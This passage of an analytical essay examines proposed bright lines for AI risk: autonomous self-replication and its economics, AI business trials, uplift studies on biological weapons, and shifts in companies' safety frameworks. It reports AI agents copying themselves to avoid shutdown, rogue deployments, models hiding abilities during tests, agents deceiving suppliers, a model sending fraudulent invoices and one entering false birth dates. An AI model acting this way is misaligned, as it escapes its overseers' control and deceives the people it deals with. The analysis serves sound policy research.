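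That loss of control made autonomous replication an early favourite for a bright line. An AI system replicates autonomously when it gets more copies of itself running without human help. A rule can also set the limit at Schelling's "none", since hardly any customer needs software that spreads without permission.

### What replication consists of

To replicate, a system needs its weights (the model's parameters), computers to run them on and money to pay for those computers. It also has to keep running when people try to stop it. Each of these requirements raises both a yes-or-no question and a question of degree.

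| Part | Yes or no | Matter of degree |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the weights | Does a full copy exist outside the developer's control? | How often could the model get past the developer's security? |
| Getting computing power | Is a copy running on a machine nobody assigned to it? | How much can it get, and for how long? |
| Earning money | Does income exceed running costs? | How large and how reliable is the surplus? |
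| Persisting | Is any copy still running? | How long does a copy last before someone removes it? |

A rule about events can rely on yes-or-no questions, but tests of ability, which developers run before any such event, mostly measure matters of degree. Someone therefore has to decide how reliably a model must succeed before it counts as able to replicate.

For open-weight models, which anyone can download, the answer to the first question is already yes. Some agents consist of instructions and stored notes used by a model rented from a company, so they may not need the weights. Such an agent could copy its instructions and notes to a new account and carry on. The company could cut off every copy if it recognised them, which it couldn't do with a model running on other people's machines. A line against copying therefore has to specify whether it covers the model, the agent or both.

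### One model on both sides of the line

Suppose each copy of an AI agent earns $60 a day, spends $50 on computing and puts the remaining $10 into a shared fund. Starting another copy costs $200. If defenders shut down 4 per cent of the copies each day, a copy lasts 25 days on average and contributes $250, enough for 1.25 new copies. If they shut down 6 per cent, a copy lasts about 17 days and contributes enough for only 0.83 of a new copy.

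| Copies shut down each day | New copies per copy | What 100 copies become in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.25 | about 3,800 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 100 |
| 6% | 0.83 | about 3 |

The gain of this loop is the number of new copies each copy makes, like the reproduction number of a disease. The three rows use the same model and differ only in the defenders.

Prices matter just as much. At a 4 per cent shutdown rate, a rise in the cost of computing from $50 to $53 a day cuts the average number of new copies each copy makes from 1.25 to 0.88. The way the copies organise themselves matters too. If each one had to save the $200 for a new copy by itself and lost its savings when it was shut down, only about 44 per cent would last the 20 days needed, and the average would fall from 1.25 to roughly 0.8.

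A copy also needs less income to cover its own costs than to replace itself. At a 6 per cent shutdown rate, every copy makes a profit while it runs, but the number of copies still falls to zero. To keep that number steady, each copy would have to earn $62 a day instead of $60.

As the population grew, the copies would also compete for the same customers, which would lower their earnings, and they would become easier to notice. The table's figure of 3,800 copies leaves out both effects.

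### What the replication tests found

The most systematic measurements come from RepliBench, a set of 20 tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The tests measure whether a model can get model weights and computing power, copy itself onto that computing power, and keep access to it. One task, for example, is to pass a financial service's identity checks. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives results for 11 of the tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

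A model with a 60 per cent average could still fail in most of its attempts to replicate. The institute found the best models much better at getting money and computing power than at copying themselves onto the machines and staying there. If a model's success rates on four successive stages were 90, 90, 40 and 20 per cent, they would average 60, but its chance of completing all four would be about 6 per cent. That figure isn't very reassuring, because fifty independent attempts would give a chance of about 96 per cent that at least one succeeded.

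The tests were also simpler than the real actions, and the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. These results are now more than a year old, and current models would probably score higher, because METR's time horizons have doubled several times since the summer of 2025. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) still cited the institute's measurements, but warned that each generation of models brings self-replication closer to working on cheap hardware.

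Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already announced that AI had crossed the line. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reported that agents built on two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, could copy themselves, use copying to avoid shutdown, and produce chains of copies. Neither model was among the most capable of its time. A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), argued that earlier evaluations had missed this ability because they tested separate subtasks, whereas the Fudan tests covered the whole task.

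The dispute is largely about what the whole task includes. The weights of an open model are easy to get, and a copy in a laboratory doesn't have to earn money to keep running or evade people searching for it. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the Fudan study and RepliBench about equally valid but found that their results conflicted. Neither study had shown an AI system replicating over a sustained period while getting resources and avoiding detection. Uuk and colleagues therefore rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", their lowest category. That rating reflects the conflict between the studies and doesn't mean the risk is small. Their review covered models available up to mid-2025.

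So AI crossed this red line in 2024 by one reasonable definition, but has not yet been shown to have crossed it by another. No government responded to the Fudan announcement as though a limit had been broken. "No self-replication" is not yet a bright line, even though it sounds clear, because some experts can declare it crossed without any visible consequence.

In a 2024 analysis of what it called rogue replication, METR asked whether a population of capable AI agents could earn money, acquire chips and resist shutdown. It found no decisive barrier to such a population becoming large, though this finding was about future agents with the necessary skills, not the models of 2024. Such a population might also be hard to eliminate but do limited damage. For example, cloud companies and chip sellers can refuse suspicious customers, and would have more reason to do so as the copies multiplied.

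More recently, METR studied rogue deployments, in which AI agents run without authorisation. Vermes writes in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* that METR expected the "plausible robustness" of such deployments to increase substantially within months. In the worked example, greater robustness would mean a lower daily chance of shutdown, which can push the population across the line even if the agents earn no more.

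### Can AI earn its keep?

In simulations, AI systems have been profitable for some time. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates, sets prices and handles late deliveries and refund demands. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* added newer results of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. All three models deceived their suppliers.

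These balances leave out the cost of running the model. A year in the simulation takes 60 to 100 million output tokens, which would cost $1,200 to $2,000 at an assumed price of $20 per million. GPT-6 Astra would still have made a large profit. But Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, four times as much as GPT-6 Astra.

In the simulation, business skill improves steadily rather than suddenly. A straight line closely fits the record scores of leading Western models, which rise by $822 a month. At that rate, AI would need almost five more years to match the estimated human score. The slope doesn't change at the point where a model starts to make money.

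Real customers have been much harder to win. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first, partly because employees talked Claude into selling at a loss. In the second phase, with newer models, better tools and a requirement to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, few weeks ended in a loss. People still delivered the goods, stocked the shelves, approved purchases and rescued Claude from bad deals. A business like this may cover its costs, but it would close without human help.

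Tests with less help have gone worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing and had spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on computing. The computing came to roughly $133 per agent per day, even though almost all the agents kept themselves asleep most of the time. An agent with these costs would have to earn more than twice as much as the one in the worked example before it could save anything towards a copy.

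One of the seven agents, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices for over $12,000 of work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. If people had paid a third of the total, the money would have covered the costs of all seven. How well an AI system runs an honest business may therefore be a poor guide to whether it can fund itself, because a system willing to cheat doesn't have to offer anything worth buying.

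The newest test used stronger models and stricter rules. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses at the end of November 2026. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a website, and the rules forbade unsolicited messages to potential customers. All 15 lost money. Together they took in about $826 from 12 sales and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

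| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first by spending little and selling nothing, which would not work for a system that had to pay for its own servers. Fable may have been closer to breaking even than its total loss of $1,013 suggests. It turned 1.7 per cent of clicks on its advertisements into purchases, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. At that higher rate, with the same average sale and no extra costs, its revenue would have risen by about $940, nearly enough to cover the loss. The trial lasted only three days, just before Christmas, so neither the losses nor this calculation is a reliable guide to a full year.

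The business tests are compatible with RepliBench, in which models did best at getting money and computing power. Opening an account or buying server time is a short task with a clear end, while a business has to keep finding customers who will pay more than it spends. Results also depend on what a model is willing to do. Faisal reports that Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Fable refused to give a false one. A model may fail to get an account because it won't lie, and a small change in training could remove that obstacle.

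### Why companies moved the threshold

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies listed autonomous replication as a capability that required safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its threshold with a checkpoint that triggers more testing but does not automatically require stronger protection. In April 2025 OpenAI moved replication to a list of research areas for dangers that did not yet meet its criteria for a full threshold. Those criteria include whether the company can measure the risk and whether the harm would be severe.

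Replication does poorly on both. A company can measure a model's skill at each step, but in the worked example the same skill can produce a growing population or a dying one. Severity is also uncertain, because a few thousand mediocre agents might be no worse than a large gang of online fraudsters. Both companies have thresholds for automated AI research, and they may have thought these would cover the more dangerous models anyway.

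A less charitable explanation is that test scores were rising quickly, and a model was about to cross a threshold that would have brought expensive obligations. The timing fits this explanation and the others equally well.

Some have dropped replication as a separate category, but *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) still has a section on it, and its tests show how hard the boundary can be to draw. In one test, an agent has to keep an AI service running as demand changes, and starting more copies is a normal way to do that. Whether the agent has done good work or replicated without permission depends on whether it stayed within the limits its operators set, such as a quota on computing power.

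### Copying or self-funding?

A line at copying is hard to draw because authorised copying is common. Companies run many copies of a model at once, and Andon Labs let its business agents start helpers of their own. The rule has to forbid only copying without permission, so it works only where operators have written down what they permit.

Self-funding avoids that problem because income and costs are numbers in an account. It is also closer to what worries people, since a system that pays for itself doesn't need an owner's money. But it would misclassify some systems. If one of Andon Labs' shops made a steady profit, it would be over the line, even though Andon Labs could close the shop's bank account at any time. An agent that ran on stolen servers, or had a wealthy supporter paying its bills, could stay below the line with no income.

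Self-funding is therefore not a better line on its own. Both self-funding and copying are proxies for whether an identifiable person can still stop the system. A rule could address that directly by requiring every AI agent that holds money or rents computing power to have a named person who can shut it down. Banks and cloud companies already check their customers' identities, so they could enforce part of this rule. They would miss the agents that matter most, those using false identities or stolen machines, but those agents would at least have had to break a clear rule to get started.

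### Too late, or the clearest line available?

The argument that both lines come too late rests partly on the order in which AI abilities are arriving. AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, while the best models can't run a small shop at a profit. An AI system inside a company can use the company's chips and doesn't need to earn money. It could help build much more capable successors, or sabotage the company's safety work, without making an unauthorised copy of itself. A government that waited for AI to fund itself might therefore act only after the more serious danger had arrived.

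Waiting for the event itself is also risky. Once copies are running on machines that nobody has identified, defenders have to keep the shutdown rate high for as long as any remain, and a developer can't recall the weights. A limit on the ability to replicate would come earlier, but it would again raise the question of what score is too high.

The argument for this line is that people with very different interests could agree on it. A developer whose model escapes loses its most valuable property, and governments gain nothing from software that none of them controls. Neither has to accept a theory of intelligence or an index of progress to see that a copy is running where nobody permitted it. A server's records can show this, while few of the other proposed lines can be checked that way.

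Visible escapes might also push governments to cooperate. The Rogue Replication Timeline, a different writer's reworking of the forecast *AI 2027*, is a fictional scenario in which self-replicating AI systems spread from mid-2026 and cause constant crises that sustain political support for international coordination. These events have not happened on that schedule, and a story is no evidence of how governments would behave. Even in the story, governments cooperate only after AI systems have crossed the line.

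The timing looks better if the line is at the first unauthorised copy rather than at a self-sustaining population. A copy on the wrong machine inside a developer's own network is a clear breach, but the developer can probably remove it within hours, long before it could pay for another. Such a line would give a warning while the gain was still close to zero. It would work only if developers looked for such copies and had to report them, because nobody outside the company would see the first one.

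## Does AI help with biological and chemical weapons have breakpoints?

An AI system that stays on its owner's servers and does only what its users ask can still contribute to a disaster if a user wants to make a weapon. Even ordinary lessons in biology and chemistry help a little with making biological or chemical weapons, so a usable rule has to specify how much help is too much rather than ban all help.

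The usual measure is uplift, the ability a person gains from AI beyond what search engines, books and other tools already give. A model that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who could have read it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) therefore compares people who have the company's models with people who have only the internet.

Uplift comes in degrees, partly because a difficult project has several stages and AI can improve the odds at each. Suppose a project has four stages, and a person has a 50 per cent chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all four is about 6 per cent. If AI raises the chance at every stage to 60 per cent, the overall chance rises to 13 per cent. At 70 per cent per stage it is 24 per cent, and at 80 per cent it is 41 per cent. The project becomes steadily more likely to succeed, without ever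 going from impossible to possible.

People may also differ in how much they gain. In a study OpenAI published in January 2024, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on planning tasks, some with only the internet and others also with a less restricted version of GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance, but they raise the possibility that people who already know the most gain the most. If so, anyone setting a single threshold for "uplift" would have to specify which users it applies to.

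### A novice reaching a known result

OpenAI and Anthropic each set a threshold based on how much a model helps beginners. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) defines "High" capability as meaningful help that enables novices with basic training to create biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's equivalent covers people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. A model would mark a natural break if it were the first to enable beginners to recreate a known weapon.

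Early experiments tested written plans. In 2023 the research institute RAND found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with language models and plans written with the internet alone. Its participants used public models, which sometimes refused to help, so the experiment may have understated what the models could do. Anthropic later removed its model's safeguards for similar trials. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the results. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than those with only the internet and made far fewer critical errors. The Future of Life Institute listed no such trial at the six other developers it compared.

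Models were also overtaking specialists on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about practical problems in a virology laboratory, and its designers left out explicitly hazardous material. Experts answering questions in their own specialities score about 22 per cent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives their score on the questions without images as 21.1 per cent. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of the experts. By June 2026 Claude Mythos 5, the model behind Claude Fable 5, had scored 56 per cent.

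Beginners who use such models do well on tests too. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices had several leading models and plenty of time to do biology tasks on a computer. They beat novices without AI on seven of eight sets of tests, and experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

The best evidence about laboratory work is much less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together served as a harmless model of the work needed to produce a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that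 normally block dangerous answers. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This is weak evidence that AI made no difference. The organisers had planned for success rates of 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without it, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

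Other measures gave some sign of help. On the task of growing cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

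The five people who succeeded without AI show that some beginners could already do the work the trial measured, so AI could only change how many. The threshold "a novice can do it" therefore needs to specify a percentage of novices, and nothing in the results suggests which one. The five people's success doesn't mean that they could have made a weapon, because the trial left out important obstacles, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

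### Replacing hands-on knowledge

One explanation for the gap between test results and laboratory results is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. If tacit knowledge were the only thing beginners lacked, an AI system that could supply it would cause a sudden change.

The laboratory results don't fit this explanation well. Anthropic's 2024 pilot had only eight participants and fairly basic tasks. Both groups did surprisingly well, and AI made no visible difference. Active Site had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so video may already convey some of what text can't.

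Wrong advice from AI explains part of the failure. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that the remaining obstacle was manual skill. But many had ordered both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had tried an approach that could have worked, so the success rate among those with a workable approach was 41 per cent, not 21 per cent. Models available in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they handle badly worded questions better.

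Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that inexperience is a weak defence, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They work at SecureBio, a nonprofit that also helped to write the virology test, and have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. Their judgment is worth taking seriously, but most beginners in the trial did not complete even simplified work within eight weeks.

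Test scores and laboratory results also diverge because of how people use the models. Experts write test questions with the right technical terms and all the relevant details, whereas a beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it and judge whether the model's answer makes sense. In the computer-based study, models working alone often did better than novices using them. In the Active Site trial, people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40 per cent of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work.

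Several obstacles held the beginners back, and each can shrink separately as models make fewer mistakes, people get used to working with them, and software companies build better ways of guiding someone through a task. A new trial would probably find more uplift than the last one, but there is no reason to expect all the obstacles to disappear at once.

### An expert reaching something new

Anthropic has a separate threshold for weapons that do not yet exist. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the work would otherwise require. Novelty is a matter of degree, since a small variation on a known weapon and an entirely new design are both new. A company also cannot directly test whether its model could help create such a weapon, because a successful test would create one.

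Companies have to rely on substitutes. Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a report on a new model's abilities and risks) for Mythos 5 describes a harmless exercise in which six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an AI expert. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist produced better plans than all three pairs with one. Graders thought comparable plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

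With only six pairs, this result could be luck, and other trials were less alarming. Five teams planned for a catastrophic scenario, and every plan had critical gaps. Mythos 5 was weak at producing original ideas and at recovering from serious errors. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought the model might already be able to replace the best experts in a few areas.

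The threshold has also changed, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated version. In September Anthropic decided that its next model, Mythos 5.1, was still below the threshold, again "with some uncertainty". In its *Review of the CB risk determination*, MCNAIR urged the company to develop new tests with outside organisations, run larger trials with people and commission independent assessments. If there were a clear breakpoint, a model's position relative to the threshold would depend less on who judged it and how.

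Experts may also be the more urgent concern. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a response to the Active Site trial, argues that uplift for experts matters more for catastrophic risk than uplift for novices, and comes first because experts have less left to learn. In Anthropic's April 2026 virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, although even their best plans were not fully workable. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents let experts try out far more designs. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five worrying cases that Anthropic found among its users, all involving scientists.

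If AI becomes dangerously helpful to experts before beginners, a limit based on beginners would be reached only after some of the danger had arrived. A limit based on experts would have to cover small amounts of help, since experts can already do most of the work, and small amounts of help are hard to detect or forbid.

### Weapons that spread

The point at which a disease can sustain its own spread is a natural break in the full sense. The number of people a chemical weapon harms depends on how much an attacker releases and how many people are nearby. But a disease that passes from person to person can keep harming people after the attacker has stopped, provided that each case infects more than one other person on average, which is the unity-gain threshold of any epidemic. Anthropic similarly argues that a virus could spread far beyond its first target in a way that is "qualitatively different"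 from weapons with local effects.

The threshold separates the most feared biological weapons from chemical ones. Toxins fall on the chemical side, as do bacteria that do not spread from person to person.

But this break comes from the weapon, not the AI. A model needs no more capability to discuss a contagious disease than to discuss one that doesn't spread, and nobody could find the threshold by testing successive models. Contagion changes how much a given amount of uplift matters. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, the expected number of successful attacks rises by 40 per cent for either kind of weapon, but with a contagious disease the attacker's supplies no longer limit the harm from each success.

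A rule can use this by restricting some subjects more than others. When Anthropic introduced its strongest filters in 2025, they covered only biological weapons, even though the threshold they were tied to also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. That choice doesn't seem to reflect where models help most, since expert chemists in the June 2026 tests rated Mythos 5's help more highly than the typical biologist did.

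A line drawn by subject is clearer than one drawn by amount of uplift, because opposed parties could largely agree on which known diseases are contagious. But it also blocks legitimate work, since people developing vaccines and treatments need much of the same knowledge. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions when it released Fable 5, because sophisticated users can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. That was close to a rule of no help at all, and it kept the model from helping many harmless users.

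### Safeguards without a visible crossing

By the spring of 2025, both companies had thresholds for uplift to beginners, and both soon had to decide whether a model had reached them. Anthropic faced that decision first, in May. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on relevant tests, and that some outside testers found its performance qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic still didn't know whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it adopted the stronger safeguards because it "could not rule out the need" for them. It said it might remove them if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

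The model was released with two kinds of safeguards. Separate AI models, called classifiers, check what users ask and what the model answers, and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Security measures such as limits on outgoing data make it harder for criminals to steal the model.

OpenAI followed within two months. In June its head of safety systems told Axios (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025) that he expected some successors of o3 to reach the High level. In July the company treated ChatGPT agent, which can use a web browser and run commands, as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says there was no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a social media post quoted by Fortune (2025) that releasing it without strong safeguards would nevertheless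 have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI described the evidence in almost the same words when it released GPT-5.

*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* points out that ChatGPT agent performed similarly to o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had placed o3 below the High threshold only a month earlier. The agent's extra tools may have justified treating it differently, but its scores alone did not show that it had crossed the threshold.

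Both companies had in effect changed the rule. Their thresholds described a model that could give a certain amount of help, but they acted when they could no longer rule out that a model could give that much. Suppose a company wants to act when uplift reaches a factor of 3, and its estimates could be 1.5 too high or too low. If it waits for proof, it acts when the estimate reaches 4.5, but if it acts as soon as it can't rule the threshold out, it acts at 1.5. The company is much more likely to act before the danger arrives under the second rule, but where the line falls then depends on the quality of the tests. Better tests would allow the company to wait longer, even though the danger had not changed.

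The timing suggests that the line in practice was expert performance. According to METR (2026), companies could use biology tests to help rule out risks while models did worse than experts, and in early 2025 models began to do better. Anthropic still uses the experts' average on the virology test as its mark of notable capability. That average is a good focal point because it stands out, but nothing about making a weapon changes when a model's score passes it by going from 21 to 23 per cent.

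More than a year of further testing produced no decisive moment either. In February 2026, Anthropic described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity" (Anthropic 2026). In June, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5 had passed the threshold for known weapons, but treated it as though it had. By September, it had concluded that Mythos 5.1 did have the capability.

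### How steep the slope might be

A smooth increase in uplift could still cause a sharp change in the number of people able to do mass harm. Suppose skill follows a bell curve, and a task requires someone four standard deviations above the average (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how much people differ). About 1 person in 30,000 can do it. If AI raises everyone's effective skill by the same amount, the number grows very quickly:

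| Boost from AI, in standard deviations | People able to do the task, out of 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 135,000 |
| 2 | 2.3 million |
| 3 | 16 million |

The first step multiplies the number by about 43. If one capable person in a million also wanted to carry out an attack, the expected number of dangerous people would rise from almost none to about two over the first two steps.

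This calculation also makes the Active Site result less reassuring. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on the three core tasks together by 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. From a starting rate of 6.6 per cent, that is a boost of only about 0.15 standard deviations. But the same boost would nearly double the number of people able to do the one-in-30,000 task, and at the top of the range the number would rise about sevenfold. AI could therefore have a much larger effect on rare skills than on fairly common ones. However, the range also includes no effect, and AI may help highly skilled people more or less than it helps beginners.

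Forecasters expect risk to rise more slowly than skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they linked a fivefold uplift in a future trial to a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. There are good reasons to expect this, since an attacker also needs materials, time and the will to go through with it. But forecasts in this area have a poor record. Before the Active Site results were known, experts and professional forecasters expected AI to raise success on the core tasks from 12 to 27 per cent.

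A steep rise in the number of capable people is a good reason to set a limit early and leave a wide margin. It doesn't show where to set the limit, because the number rises at every step in the table. The largest relative increase comes in the first step and the largest absolute increase in the last, but a different assumption about the difficulty of the task would change where both occur.

Steepness also makes slow measurement more dangerous. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run. Four new leading models appeared while it was under way, and the results came out six months after it ended. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and having safeguards ready before a trial shows that they are needed. That would work for models that companies run on their own servers, where they can tighten the filters after a bad result,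 but not for open-weight models, which people can keep using once they have downloaded them.

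## What happened when companies fixed capability lines in advance?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for help with weapons are part of longer documents called frontier safety frameworks. In these, a developer names a dangerous ability before its models have it and explains how it will test for that ability. If a model turns out to have it, the developer is supposed to add stronger safeguards, or stop if it can't. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and called these promises if-then commitments.

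Companies fix capability lines in advance so that they can decide what to do while the danger is still hypothetical and no finished product is waiting for release. Anthropic also hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. That could work only if outsiders could see that a model had reached the threshold, so the threshold had to be a bright line.

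### One danger, three companies

Companies put their thresholds in different places and don't always measure the same thing. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the wording of three companies' policies on cyberattacks:

| Company and date of policy | What puts a model over the line |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | It removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
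| OpenAI, "Critical" (April 2025) | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | It gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | No threshold |

OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm the model would add compared with a world without generative AI. Suppose a model can break into a reasonably well-defended company network by itself, but criminals can already hire people to do this at about the same price. The model would probably meet OpenAI's High threshold because it automates the whole attack, but it could fall short of Google DeepMind's because it adds little harm. Anterola and colleagues thought the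 two thresholds described roughly the same danger, but they agreed that a model could meet OpenAI's without meeting Google DeepMind's.

Anthropic's policy would not have applied to this model. In 2025 the company listed destructive cyberattacks as a possible serious risk without defining a threshold, and in February 2026 it dropped the category.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, which a model would cross by completing every step of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The limit on successful attacks is therefore "none", as Schelling recommended, which avoids an argument about whether the right success rate is 5 or 10 per cent. No model had completed the attack before 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten.

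### Why tests give a range

Even a line at the first success is not entirely bright, because chance affects the test result. A model with a true success rate of 5 per cent will fail every attempt in about 60 per cent of ten-attempt tests. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent. Anterola and colleagues try to guard against a single lucky run by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the method they chose, one success is always enough to meet that requirement.

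Results also depend on how hard the testers try. In the attack simulation, giving models 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved their results by up to 59 per cent, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. A model that never finishes the attack with 10 million tokens might finish it with more. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its own tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. A score is best read as the least a model can do, because a determined attacker may get more out of the model than the testers did.

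Easy tests soon stop being informative. Leading models score about 93 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, so it can hardly distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Harder tests let companies choose how to run them. On CyberGym, which uses real software flaws, the best success rate on the full set of 1,507 tasks was about 20 per cent, but OpenAI reported 81.8 per cent for GPT-5.5 on a subset, using its own set-up. A rule that mentioned only "CyberGym" would let the company pick either figure. The tests that could settle whether a model has crossed a line are often slow. The laboratory trials of biological uplift, for example, ended after stronger models had appeared.

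Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed as a limitation of its analysis that this awareness might be more common than it believed. The other problems make scores less precise, but this one could make them too low, because a model able to hide an ability would score poorly. The developer would have the least reason to trust low scores from its most capable models.

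### From fixed levels to risk reports

Under its early policies, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research institute GovAI, describes an exception in a footnote. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version extended the exception to any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

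According to the change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy too. The original policy called for a safety margin, so that tests would give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in method) short of a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure because it couldn't predict how large the margin needed to be. It also stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required an argument that each model was far enough from the thresholds.

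Until March 2025, Anthropic had also promised to define the tests for the next level of capability by the time it built models at the current one. It dropped the promise because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". For example, a model might reach the threshold for weapons long before the one for automated research.

When Anthropic introduced its stronger weapons safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it also narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the model.

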